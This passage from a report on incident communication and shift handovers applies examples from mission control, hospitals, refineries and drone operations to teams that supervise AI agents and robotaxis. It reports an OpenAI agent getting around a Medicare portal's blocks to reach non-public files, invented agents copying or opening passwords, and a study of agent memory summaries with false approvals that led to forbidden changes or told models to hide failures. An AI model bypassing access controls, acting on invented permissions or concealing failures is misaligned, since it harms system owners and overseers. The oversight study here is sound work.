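Before calling a colleague, a controller could also listen to that colleague's support loop to judge how busy the team was and decide when to interrupt. The caller said the colleague's name and then their own, and the colleague answered "Go ahead" or "Standby". In a crisis, anyone could break in on the Flight Director loop by saying "Break! Break!", though this was rare.

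NASA used 164 voice loops on STS-76, and a controller typically followed at least four at once. This was manageable because only important matters went on the Flight Director loop, and controllers could adjust the volume of each loop so that the one that mattered most was the loudest. It also helped that NASA set up conference loops in advance for foreseeable failures, so nobody had to work out whom to invite while dealing with a failure.

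Patterson and colleagues observed a system that experienced controllers liked, but they did not compare it with another way of communicating. The controllers had also trained together for years in realistic simulations. A newcomer listening to four conversations at once might not follow any of them. A robotaxi company or AI laboratory could still copy the basic rule of letting many people listen but only a few speak.

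### Houston and the space station's other control centres

The International Space Station has several control centres. Houston is in overall charge, Moscow runs the Russian part, and centres near Munich and in Tsukuba, Japan, manage the European and Japanese laboratories. Another, in Huntsville, Alabama, coordinates American experiments. Voice loops connect the centres, so a controller in Germany can listen to Houston without calling anyone there. Much of the work follows procedures agreed long beforehand, and the loops are most useful when an experiment departs from those procedures.

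Good communication between teams can't make up for having no way to control the system. In July 2021 the thrusters on Nauka, a newly docked Russian module, fired by mistake and turned the International Space Station around one and a half times. Zebulon Scoville, the flight director in Houston, declared an emergency. He told *The New York Times* that the module could take commands only directly from ground stations in Russia, and that the ISS would not pass over one for more than an hour. Controllers used thrusters on other Russian parts of the station to steady it until Nauka's stopped firing.

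### The software incident channel

Companies that run computer services use a simpler arrangement, in which an incident commander coordinates everyone else. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* describes the other roles. An operations team does the technical work, and only its members may change the system. A communications lead sends regular updates to managers and other teams. A planner handles longer-term matters, such as finding people to relieve the first responders. The commander does any job that nobody else has taken on.

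The book illustrates the rule about changes with an invented outage in which an engineer, trying to help, alters the system without telling the others and makes the problem worse. The communications lead answers the executives who would otherwise call the technical staff every ten minutes.

Responders usually join a voice call for quick decisions and a chat channel for the written record. Suppose the commander asks Priya, an engineer, to stop job 4172 because its software agent is copying passwords, and to report when the job has stopped. Priya repeats the job number, stops the job and confirms that it is no longer getting output from the model. Someone writes the order and the time in the chat. Naming Priya keeps everyone from waiting for somebody else to stop the job.

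Repeating an order back catches simple errors. In a hospital study, Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) asked people who received laboratory results by telephone to repeat them, which exposed 29 errors in 822 calls. But repetition confirms only that the listener heard the words. In a flight simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, a captain who suspected a fuel leak in one wing asked the first officer, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer answered "No", because he was managing to keep the unbalanced plane level. Repeating the question back would not have helped, and the crew spent another ten minutes establishing that the leak was real.

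Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back prevents many serious misunderstandings, and put more trust in explaining the purpose of a request. For example, if Priya knows why she has been asked to stop job 4172, she can point out that job 4173 is also copying passwords.

The commander also has to force decisions. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a debate between three experts could use up all the time available. A commander can announce that the run will pause at 12:30 unless somebody shows before then that the alert is false. Anyone who objects then has a deadline, and the team doesn't have to wait for everyone to reply.

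#### The cost of adding people

Every extra responder brings knowledge and also creates work for the others. Klein and colleagues list four costs:

- People wait for others to finish.
- They spend effort passing work on.
- They carry on in the old direction after the plan has changed.
- They find it harder to work out what went wrong when many people are acting at once.

A team of 15 has 105 pairs of people who could talk to each other, compared with ten pairs in a team of five. If everyone reports to a commander instead, the team of 15 needs only 14 connections. The commander then becomes the bottleneck, because hearing from each of the others for one minute takes 14 minutes, nearly half of OpenAI's 30 minutes. American emergency services recommend that one supervisor direct three to seven people. A bigger team can split into groups whose leaders report to the commander, and anyone without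 a task can leave the call and follow the chat.

### Voice, chat and tickets

A ticket is a record of one problem in a shared tracking system. Each communication medium makes some parts of incident work easier and others harder.

| | Voice call | Group chat | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to days |
| Interruption | High, since everyone has to listen to one speaker | Moderate | Low |
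| Record | None, unless someone records it or takes notes | Automatic, but mixed with chatter | Automatic and orderly |
| Joining late | Hard without interrupting | Possible but slow | Easy if the summary is up to date |

Clark and Brennan attribute many of these differences to what each medium lets people do. On the telephone, a listener can say "okay" at the right moment, but the words disappear. In typed conversation the words remain, but an "okay" may appear after two other messages, making it unclear which one it answers. Someone writing an email or ticket can revise it before anyone sees it, which makes the message clearer but takes longer.

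Voice suits the few minutes when a team has to settle an unclear situation. Chat is better for exact text, such as a command or an account name. A ticket is enough when the problem won't get worse before morning. If a team makes a decision by voice and forgets to write it down, it will confuse whoever joins next and may later be unable to establish who approved what. NASA avoided this problem by recording some of its voice loops for replay.

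People who join an incident late have trouble catching up, even with a full written record. If a team posts three messages a minute, someone who arrives after two hours has 360 to read, which takes half an hour at five seconds each. The communications lead can prevent this delay by keeping a short summary at the top of the channel, with the current theory, the actions under way, the decisions made and the time of the last update. A newcomer can read that in a minute and ask better questions.

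An incident may also disable the channel that teams use to communicate. When Facebook went offline in October 2021, the fault disabled many of the internal tools its engineers would have used to fix it. Some software agents can post to a company's chat service, and an agent with stolen credentials might be able to read it. A laboratory needs a second channel that its agents cannot reach, and people should practise using it so that they can find the telephone number even at 3 a.m.

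### Contact with outsiders

People outside the organisation can't hear its voice calls or read its chat, and they often don't know whom to call. The San Francisco dispatchers had a number for Waymo during the power cut, but they waited on hold. Sometimes the remote team has the information and must decide whether to contact people outside, as in the three cases below.

#### Passengers who do not wake up

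In 2025 Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home from a birthday party. He woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). As early as January 2023, San Francisco officials complained to state regulators that staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, had called 911 three times about unresponsive passengers who turned out to be asleep.

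The remote staff know the passenger isn't answering and can decide to call for help, but they cannot shake the passenger's shoulder or feel for a pulse. Using the public emergency line from a distance is awkward because a 911 call normally goes to the centre nearest the caller. Someone in Arizona who wants an ambulance in Los Angeles needs another way to reach the dispatchers there. The dispatcher will then ask whether the passenger is breathing, which a cabin camera may not show.

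Staff who have failed to wake a passenger are right to call emergency services, because someone whose heart has stopped can suffer brain damage within minutes. But each false alarm occupies a fire crew that someone else may need. Staff could wake more sleepers before calling by stopping the car, turning up the sound and flashing the cabin lights, with a strict limit of a minute or so. When they call, they should tell the dispatcher exactly what they have seen and tried, because a dispatcher is likely to take "unresponsive" as a sign of a medical emergency, even if the caller means only that the passenger didn't answer.

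#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government website refused it some information. The site holds statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the blocks, reached both public and non-public files, and wrote files onto an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports that the agent reached both kinds of files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

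OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, during a wider review that followed the Hugging Face breach. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, reported the intrusion to the government's cybersecurity centre five days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the intrusion on 24 September.

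| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Intrusion to discovery by OpenAI | About 6 to 11 weeks |
| Discovery to notifying Australia | 10 to 40 days |
| Notification to the report to the cybersecurity centre | 5 days |
| That report to the public announcement | 9 days |

Detecting the intrusion took the most time, but Albanese objected most to OpenAI's delay in reporting it once the company knew. He complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long". During those weeks only OpenAI could report the intrusion, because the Australian government apparently had not noticed it. OpenAI could have called the cybersecurity centre's 24-hour telephone hotline. In August, the company had acknowledged that someone must be responsible for the decision to tell outsiders.

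The agency needed to preserve its records and look for the files the agent had left, and it could start only once it knew about the incident. OpenAI may have wanted to establish the facts before alarming a government, and the damage proved small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But OpenAI could have sent a first message with the date, the system and the accounts involved, and added that the investigation was continuing.

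The government also had communication problems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra, and a taskforce is reviewing how the government handles AI incidents.

#### A user OpenAI did not report

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for what it called "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but did not because the case fell short of its threshold, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack.

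*The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. Company leaders decided not to, so some of the people who knew most about the conversations disagreed with the decision. OpenAI could have contacted the police at any time, but its own rule prevented it.

Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the killings. OpenAI also sees many violent fantasies and stories that lead to nothing, and reporting them all would give the police too many false alarms and expose harmless users to investigation. But a requirement that harm be imminent is hard to meet when a company sees only the conversations. The police may already know about earlier threats or access to guns, and can consider a worrying account alongside that information. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would report such an account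 under its revised rules, and it promised to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

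## Handovers between shifts, sites and specialists

When a supervisor passes an incident to somebody else, the handover should transfer both information and responsibility. The British Medical Association's definition, quoted in *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on responsibility. It describes handover as a transfer of "professional responsibility and accountability" for some or all of a patient's care.

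A handover transfers both information and responsibility, and either can move without the other. If a supervisor writes a thorough note and logs off before anyone has agreed to take over, the next page still goes to that supervisor, who may be asleep. If the paging software switches to the next name on the rota at 8 a.m., before the two people have spoken, the new responder is responsible for an incident they know nothing about. Two people can also both believe they are in charge, and one may restart a job that the other has just stopped.

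### Shift changes, site changes and escalations

A shift change happens at a known time and covers everything in progress, and the outgoing person usually leaves soon afterwards. In hospitals, the change to the night shift is particularly risky. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the night doctor takes on more patients, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior colleagues. A night responder at an AI laboratory is in a similar position if they cover systems that several teams look after during the day.

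Waymo's human agents probably have little to pass on at the end of a shift, because they usually finish a request within seconds. The exceptions are unfinished cases, such as a car that has been blocking a street for half an hour while a tow truck is on its way.

Handing work over between sites in different time zones can let both people work in daylight. But they can't look at the same screen together, their tools may be set up differently, and "by nine" can mean a different time at each site. Teams can avoid confusion about times by giving them all in UTC, the international reference time.

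An escalation to a specialist usually concerns a single problem and comes without warning, often before the first-line supervisor understands what is wrong. The supervisor and the specialist need to agree whether the specialist is advising or taking over. Otherwise the alert can go unhandled because the supervisor thinks the specialist now owns it, while the specialist thinks she has only answered a question.

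Information can also get lost inside the specialist's own organisation. About 61% of American hospitals cannot perform the emergency procedure that reopens a blocked heart artery, so they send patients elsewhere. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes these transfers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A heart specialist there accepts the patient by telephone, but a different doctor may treat the patient on arrival, and the two doctors may never speak. The hospital records the calls, but the treating doctor has no easy way to listen to them.

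We found no study of handovers at an AI laboratory or a robotaxi centre. The evidence comes from older fields, and hospitals have produced the most.

### I-PASS

I-PASS is a method for handing over hospital patients. Its name stands for five parts:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since, and the plan.
- Action list: what the next doctor has to do.
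- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and how to respond.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor summarises what they have heard and asks questions.

The main test of I-PASS, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), compared error rates before and after nine hospitals introduced it, across 10,740 admissions. The study ran from 2011 to 2013 at hospitals training junior doctors in paediatrics in the United States and Canada, according to The Hospitalist's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*. Medical errors fell by 23%. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm to patients that better care would have avoided, fell by 30%, from about 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handovers took no longer than before.

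A before-and-after study cannot prove that I-PASS caused the improvement, as The Hospitalist (2015) pointed out. The hospitals may have changed in other ways at the same time, and there was no comparison group without I-PASS. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which partly answers this objection because it means the patients had probably not just become less ill. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and the study can't show why the other three did worse.

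The study also does not show which part of the programme worked. Besides the five-part format, the doctors received training, senior colleagues watched their handovers and gave feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign to keep the method in use. A company that copied only the format, by putting five boxes on a form, might not get the same benefit.

Later studies give stronger evidence that handovers improve than that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the I-PASS programme began, eight of the nine features they measured were still better than before, but outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly. Most readmissions have nothing to do with a handover, so a study of this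 size could easily miss a real benefit. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites other research that found lasting improvements in patient safety in a range of settings, but says it is less clear how well the method lasts among more experienced doctors.

### Handovers in control rooms

Supervisors of automated systems have more in common with control-room staff than with doctors. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, listed 21 handover strategies and looked for them in observations from four kinds of control room.

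| Setting | Hours observed | Typical length of a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle mission control, Texas | 67 | 10 minutes |
| Two nuclear power plants, Canada | 177 | 10–15 minutes |
| Railway dispatch centre, United States | 60 | 5–10 minutes |
| Ambulance dispatch centre, Toronto | 118 | 1–5 minutes |

In all four settings, the outgoing and incoming people talked face to face, and the incoming person asked questions. Staff put off other work until the handover was finished, though they still paid some attention to the displays. The incoming person also checked the state of the system independently. At the nuclear plants, operators did this by touring the control panels and alarms, which they called "walking the board".

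In each control room, it was obvious who was in charge. At the nuclear plants and in both dispatch centres, the incoming person took the outgoing person's seat. Dispatchers and mission controllers also took over the audio channel. An ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in a headset before the other person had handed over. Remote teams have no chair or headset to pass on, so they need a substitute that everyone can see, such as a single name at the top of the incident channel.

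Mission control had the most thorough handovers. The outgoing controller first wrote a one-paragraph summary in the log, then worked beside the incoming controller for an hour to correct any misunderstandings. Waymo's example shifts also overlap by an hour. Specialists on call got a 15-minute update every day, even if nothing was wrong, so they could take over quickly.

Outgoing controllers also explained what they thought should happen and why. In one case, a power unit on the shuttle had a hydraulic leak, and the outgoing controller thought the crew should switch it off during re-entry. Knowing the reasons, the next controller could defend the recommendation if somebody reopened the question. When the diagnosis of another fault was still uncertain, the outgoing controller kept responsibility for several extra hours. This avoids a handover in the middle of a diagnosis but leaves a tired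 person in charge, so it works better for a problem that will soon be settled than for one that could last all night.

A handover can also expose mistakes, because the incoming person hasn't spent hours believing the outgoing person's explanation. In 16 handovers between shuttle controllers, the incoming controllers asked 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to find errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

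Patterson and colleagues never saw anyone repeat information back, which I-PASS requires, or go through topics in the same order every time, which it encourages. This isn't strong evidence against either practice, because the observers had collected their notes for other purposes and could have missed some examples, and nobody tested whether any of the 21 strategies worked. Remote teams also have more reason to repeat information back, because they lack the shared displays that these staff had and can't see each other's faces.

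### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists poor communication between shifts among the causes. Two crews were starting up a 170-foot tower that separated raffinate, a flammable liquid used in petrol, into a lighter and a heavier part.

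At 2:15 a.m., the night lead operator was in a small control room near the equipment and began filling the tower and the connected pipes and heat exchangers. He stopped when the level gauge, which measured only the bottom nine feet of the tower, read 99%. The written procedure did not provide for a pause there, and he did not mark which steps he had completed.

He went home shortly before 5 a.m., about an hour early. He briefly described his work to his supervisor and to the night board operator, who was running two other units from the central control room. The log entry for the next crew read, "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the name of the unit, and to "pack" equipment meant to fill it.

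The day board operator arrived at 6:06 and talked with the night board operator, who left at 6:23. The night operator had not filled the tower and could add little to the log. An experienced day supervisor came in more than an hour late, at about 7:15, and spoke to nobody from the night shift. Meanwhile, managers left a meeting understanding that the startup would not go ahead, because the storage tanks seemed to be full. Nobody told the operators this, and the day supervisor told them to begin the startup.

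Liquid began to flow into the tower again at 9:51. After a confused exchange about which tanks were full, the day board operator kept the valve at the bottom of the tower closed, and for about three hours almost nothing flowed out. At 10:47 the experienced supervisor left because of a family emergency, and nobody with his knowledge replaced him. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the faulty gauge showed a level of 78% and falling. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed, and at 1:20 the vapour exploded.

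| What the day operators needed to know | Who knew it | Why it didn't help them |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge had reached 99% | The night lead operator | The day board operator saw a similar reading but thought it was normal |
| The pipes and heat exchangers were also full | The night lead operator | The log did not mention them |
| Which startup steps were complete | The night lead operator | He had not marked them in the procedure |
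| The startup was not supposed to go ahead | People at the managers' meeting | Nobody told the operators |
| A second high-level alarm had failed | Nobody | The night crew had not noticed that it stayed silent |

The missing detail about the pipes mattered because of how the day board operator interpreted the gauge. In his experience, the level dropped during a startup as liquid left the tower to fill the other equipment, so when the reading fell, he believed this was happening again. If he had known the equipment was already full, he would have had one less reason to trust the gauge.

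A better handover might not have prevented the explosion. The second alarm had failed without anyone noticing, so its silence was reassuring and no handover form could have reported the fault. Operators had overfilled the tower in most earlier startups, and supervisors had postponed repairs to the gauge. Still, a face-to-face talk between the man who had filled the tower and the man who restarted it would have taken a few minutes. BP had no policy on communication between shifts at Texas City, although its refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had adopted one after studying its own handovers.

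The departure at 10:47 was a different kind of failure. The experienced supervisor had a good reason to leave, but BP's rules required someone with his expertise to oversee a startup. The other supervisor on duty had very little experience of the unit and was busy elsewhere. People on AI supervision teams also leave suddenly in the middle of a shift, so these teams need a rule for when that happens. The simplest rule is to stop any work that requires a specialist until another specialist has accepted it.

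### The drone crash near Nogales

A transfer of control can also go wrong when the same person is in charge before and after it. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had accidentally shut down the engine by switching from one console to another, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

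The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew from one while a second person operated the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
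| Middle | Closes the fuel valve | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

During the flight, the pilot's console froze, and he decided to transfer control to the camera console. The checklist required him to first set the camera console's levers to match his own. He didn't consult it, and later said he had been in a "hurry", according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The lever on the camera console was in the middle, where camera operators usually left it. When that console took control of the aircraft, the lever closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.

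The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the second console did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator did not need it. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and SKYbrary reports that a technician mistook it for a lost satellite connection. The pilot suspected that the second console had frozen too, so he cut the connection, which made the drone follow a pre-programmed route. Without power, the drone sank until hills and the horizon blocked its radio signal. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

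The fault lay in the settings of the console that took over. The pilot needed no briefing, since he had been flying the aircraft himself. The NTSB blamed his failure to use the checklist and noted that the instructor who should have been with him was absent. But the design made the mistake easy to make. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had shut down a similar drone's engine in the same way, though they managed to restart it. After the crash, the manufacturer proposed a better safeguard, which would block any transfer while the two consoles' levers were in different positions.

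AI supervisors could run into a similar problem. Suppose a responder in London takes over from one in San Francisco, and each has a personal dashboard. The London responder once set hers to hide alerts from test environments. She is fully briefed on a test, but she sees no alert when it goes wrong. Software could compare the two dashboards before the handover and show any settings that differ.

### Passing a drone between continents

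Military crews routinely transfer control of remotely piloted aircraft between ground stations. The US Air Force calls its arrangement remote split operations. A crew near the runway takes off using a direct radio link, then hands the aircraft to a crew that flies it by satellite and may be thousands of miles away in Nevada. Before landing, the remote crew hands control back to the crew at the airfield. The main reason is that satellite signals can take a second or more to make the round trip, a delay that is tolerable at high altitude but dangerous close to the ground.

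A Predator B can stay in the air for more than 30 hours, so the distant crew may also change shifts several times in one flight. At every transfer, the crews have to agree on the aircraft's position, fuel, faults and orders. The receiving crew has to set its controls to match, and only one station can be in command at a time. The first crew should stay available until the second confirms that the aircraft responds.

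When one site hands over supervision of AI agents to another, the incoming responder could start a harmless test job and stop it from their own computer before the outgoing site signs off. If the stop control didn't work, perhaps because of an expired password, they would find out before they needed it.

### A handover note for a team supervising AI agents

The note below is based on these cases and written for an imaginary laboratory. Leila, in San Francisco, hands over to Owen, in London, at 08:00 UTC, which in winter is midnight for her and 8 a.m. for him.

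| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Running jobs | 5310: 40 agents fixing code, ends 14:00. 5318: 12 agents testing a password system in a sandbox, ends 11:00 |
| Open alerts and owners | 06:40, job 5318: an agent opened a file of real staff passwords. Leila owns this until Owen accepts it |
| Silenced alarms | "Repeated login failures" for job 5318, silenced by Leila at 05:50, returns at 09:50. The test causes hundreds of failures |
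| Changed thresholds | Job 5310: the alert for outside connections now needs 500 a minute, raised from 100 at 03:15. The security lead approved this until the job ends |
| Explanations ruled out | The file is not part of the test |
| Conditions for stopping | Stop job 5318 at once if any agent tries a password from the file. Owen needs nobody's permission |
| Next decision | By 08:45, Owen decides whether job 5318 may continue |

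Without the fields for silenced alarms and changed thresholds, Owen would assume that every alarm was working normally, because these changes are invisible when everything is quiet. Each entry includes an end time so that a temporary change doesn't become permanent because the person who made it went home.

The condition for stopping lets Owen act on Leila's reasoning without waking her. It also makes a decision to continue provisional. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run did not need to stop. Later responders could have learned from a written condition which new evidence should change that advice.

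Leila and Owen go through the note on a call, then Owen explains it back in his own words. He says he will stop job 5310 if an agent tries one of the passwords. Leila corrects the job number. Stopping 5310 would have interrupted 40 harmless agents and left the 12 suspicious ones running.

Owen then asks how he would know that an agent had tried a password. Leila realises that a failed attempt would look like any other failed login, and that she has silenced the alarm for failed logins until 09:50. Both lines of the note were accurate, but together they meant that Owen might never see the event he was supposed to act on. They switch the alarm back on for the accounts in the file.

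Owen also asks how Leila knows that the file isn't part of the test. She says the engineer who designed the test told her so in a message, but was answering from memory. They change the entry to "probably not part of the test, unconfirmed", and Owen asks the engineer to check.

Owen found these problems by working out what he would have to do. He would have missed them all if he had read the note alone or repeated it word for word. The conversation takes about ten minutes, similar to the handovers Patterson and colleagues timed in mission control.

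Leila still has to hand responsibility to Owen. He writes in the incident channel that he is taking over at 08:12, and the paging system replaces her name with his. She sends a test page and waits until he acknowledges it. If Owen had not turned up, the system should have kept sending pages to Leila and alerted her manager, because switching automatically at 08:00 would have left nobody in charge.

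### Summaries written by AI

A language model could draft such a handover note in seconds, and hospitals already use AI for similar work. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, describe a system for nurses at several hospitals in Taiwan. The evidence suggests that AI summaries are usually good, but they leave things out and sometimes present a possibility as fact.

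In a Dutch hospital, clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one written by a doctor and one by AI, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the AI versions were about as accurate and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%. They rejected nine AI summaries. A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay rather than a single shift, so the comparison is only a rough guide to handovers.

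Emergency departments have had similar results. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, found that AI could write accurate summaries but sometimes left out relevant information or made things up. On average, the errors had little potential for harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Developing and evaluating large language model-generated emergency medicine handoff notes* (2025) describes an earlier study in which AI notes were more detailed than doctors' notes but scored slightly lower for usefulness and safety.

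Wrenn and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the calls about heart patients. It summarised 31 calls, and junior doctors who listened to the recordings gave the summaries an average of 4.6 out of 5. But several times, a summary listed a drug as given when a doctor on the call had said it was under consideration or ready to give. A doctor who believed this might withhold a drug the patient still needed. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven included times that nobody on the call had mentioned. The reviewers often disagreed about the scores, and the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

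Software can also check whether people's notes are complete. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes models trained to find gaps in handover notes. One caught about 76% of the notes that lacked safety information. All the notes were artificial, and performance on real ones could be worse. Such a checker could be a useful reminder, as long as staff don't assume that every unflagged note is complete.

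A more promising approach combines computer records with the outgoing person's account. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts facts from both, records where each fact came from and marks contradictions before writing a handover report. The researchers tested it on 13 unfinished tasks from an experiment in which people worked under time pressure. Its reports contained about as much useful information as those from a language model given both sources, and substantially fewer false statements. The researchers estimated usefulness with a formula and did not observe anyone resuming a task from the reports.

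They also found that people's own reports contained a lot of strategic advice that could not be obtained from the logs. In Leila's note, software could fill in the running jobs, silenced alarms and changed thresholds from system records, probably more reliably than a tired person. Leila would still have to write the explanations and the conditions for stopping, because they depend on her judgment.

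Better evidence may come from a randomised trial, the University of Pennsylvania's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial (SHIFT)*, in which some hospital doctors get AI drafts of their handovers and others don't. Its estimated completion date is July 2026 (Syfrah, 2025). The trial measures writing time and exhaustion, so it may show that AI saves work but not whether the next doctor makes fewer mistakes.

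AI agents also write handover notes for themselves. When an agent's working memory fills up, it writes a summary and continues from that, often without any person having read it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined whether such summaries contain false statements about what the agent is allowed to do.

Chu gave two small models artificial office and coding tasks and kept a separate record of every permission. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the models' summaries contained a restriction that did not exist, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false approval. The real rates may be higher, because reviewers read only the summaries that a simple filter had flagged. At a rate of 1.3%, a laboratory whose agents wrote 10,000 summaries a day would get about 130 with false approvals.

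In one task, a manager approved a change and later withdrew the approval, but the summary still listed the change as approved. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it made the forbidden change twice. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, the agent never made the change. Across 120 restarts from summaries with false approvals, the same edit cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. In a later set of 48 restarts, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

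Chu cites an OpenAI report of a related problem in two models in training. 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's contained instructions to do things such as hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI says a change to its training lowered the rate.

A false record of approval is especially dangerous at a shift change. If Owen asks an agent why it changed a file and the agent's summary records an approval from Leila, he can't tell whether she gave it because he wasn't working that night, and she may be asleep. The handover note should therefore copy permissions from the system that grants them, and Owen should check that system before he accepts an agent's account.

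## Comparison with remote intensive care, drone flight and air traffic control

Hospitals have run remote supervision centres since about 2000, long before robotaxis carried passengers, and researchers have tested some of these centres in large trials. Delivery drones and remote airport towers are newer, but regulators have given more thought to how many aircraft or airports one person may handle.

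### Remote intensive care

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs may fail at any moment. Many hospitals have too few intensivists, the specialist doctors who run these units, to keep one on site at all hours. In remote intensive care, or tele-ICU, a team at a central hub follows patients in several hospitals through cameras, bedside monitors and electronic records.

*Operation analysis of the tele-critical care service demonstrates value delivery* (Laudanski, Huffenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes the hub at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. Three or four nurses, a respiratory therapist and a coordinator worked each 12-hour shift, joined by one intensivist from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. They covered 295 beds in seven hospitals, or 74 to 98 beds per remote nurse. A bedside nurse had two patients. The remote ratio was possible only because the bedside staff did nearly all the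 work. *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU* describes a Japanese hub with one remote nurse for up to 50 patients.

Penn's hub had to respond immediately to emergencies, within 15 minutes to urgent problems and within two hours to routine ones. Nurses and therapists settled what they could and escalated the rest to the intensivist. According to staff logs, they dealt with 39,915 matters in about a year, and 465 of them (1.2%) were emergencies. Laudanski and colleagues estimate that a remote doctor or nurse can handle about 36 matters in a shift. But nurses took 18 minutes per matter on average, so 36 would take up 90% of a nurse's shift, well above the 70% at which the Navy study suggested that performance declines.

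The hub mainly advised. The bedside team kept primary responsibility for the patients and could call the hub by telephone, text message or an emergency button in each room. If the connection failed, the patient still had a nurse nearby, whereas a robotaxi or a software agent usually has nobody beside it.

### Why the trials disagree

Lilly and colleagues (2011) reported one of the most favourable results. They studied 6,290 adults in seven ICUs at an academic hospital in Massachusetts between April 2005 and September 2007, according to HealthExec's report on the *JAMA* paper. The units adopted remote care one after another, and the researchers compared 1,529 patients treated before the change with 4,761 treated after it. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 13.6% to 11.8%, and the average stay from 13.3 days to 9.8.

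After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 60% lower with remote care. Without adjustment, they were only about 15% lower, so most of the apparent benefit depends on the assumption that the later patients were much sicker. The hospital may also have improved for other reasons over those 30 months. Even so, *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) rated the study's risk of bias as moderate, a better rating than it gave any other non-randomised study of ICU deaths.

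The TELESCOPE trial in Brazil had a stronger design. Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*. They used cluster randomisation, randomly assigning 30 whole ICUs in public hospitals, rather than individual patients, to usual care or remote care. In the remote group, an intensivist led a video round with the local team every weekday. These units also received 19 treatment protocols and a monthly performance review.

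Remote care did not shorten intensive care stays or reduce hospital mortality. According to Critical Care Reviews, stays averaged 8.1 days for the 7,471 patients in the remote group and 7.1 days for the 7,759 patients in the other group. After adjustment, stays were 8.2% longer with remote care, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer, so the trial does not show that remote care lengthened them. Hospital mortality was 41.6% with remote care and 40.2% without, a difference that is also too small to support a conclusion.

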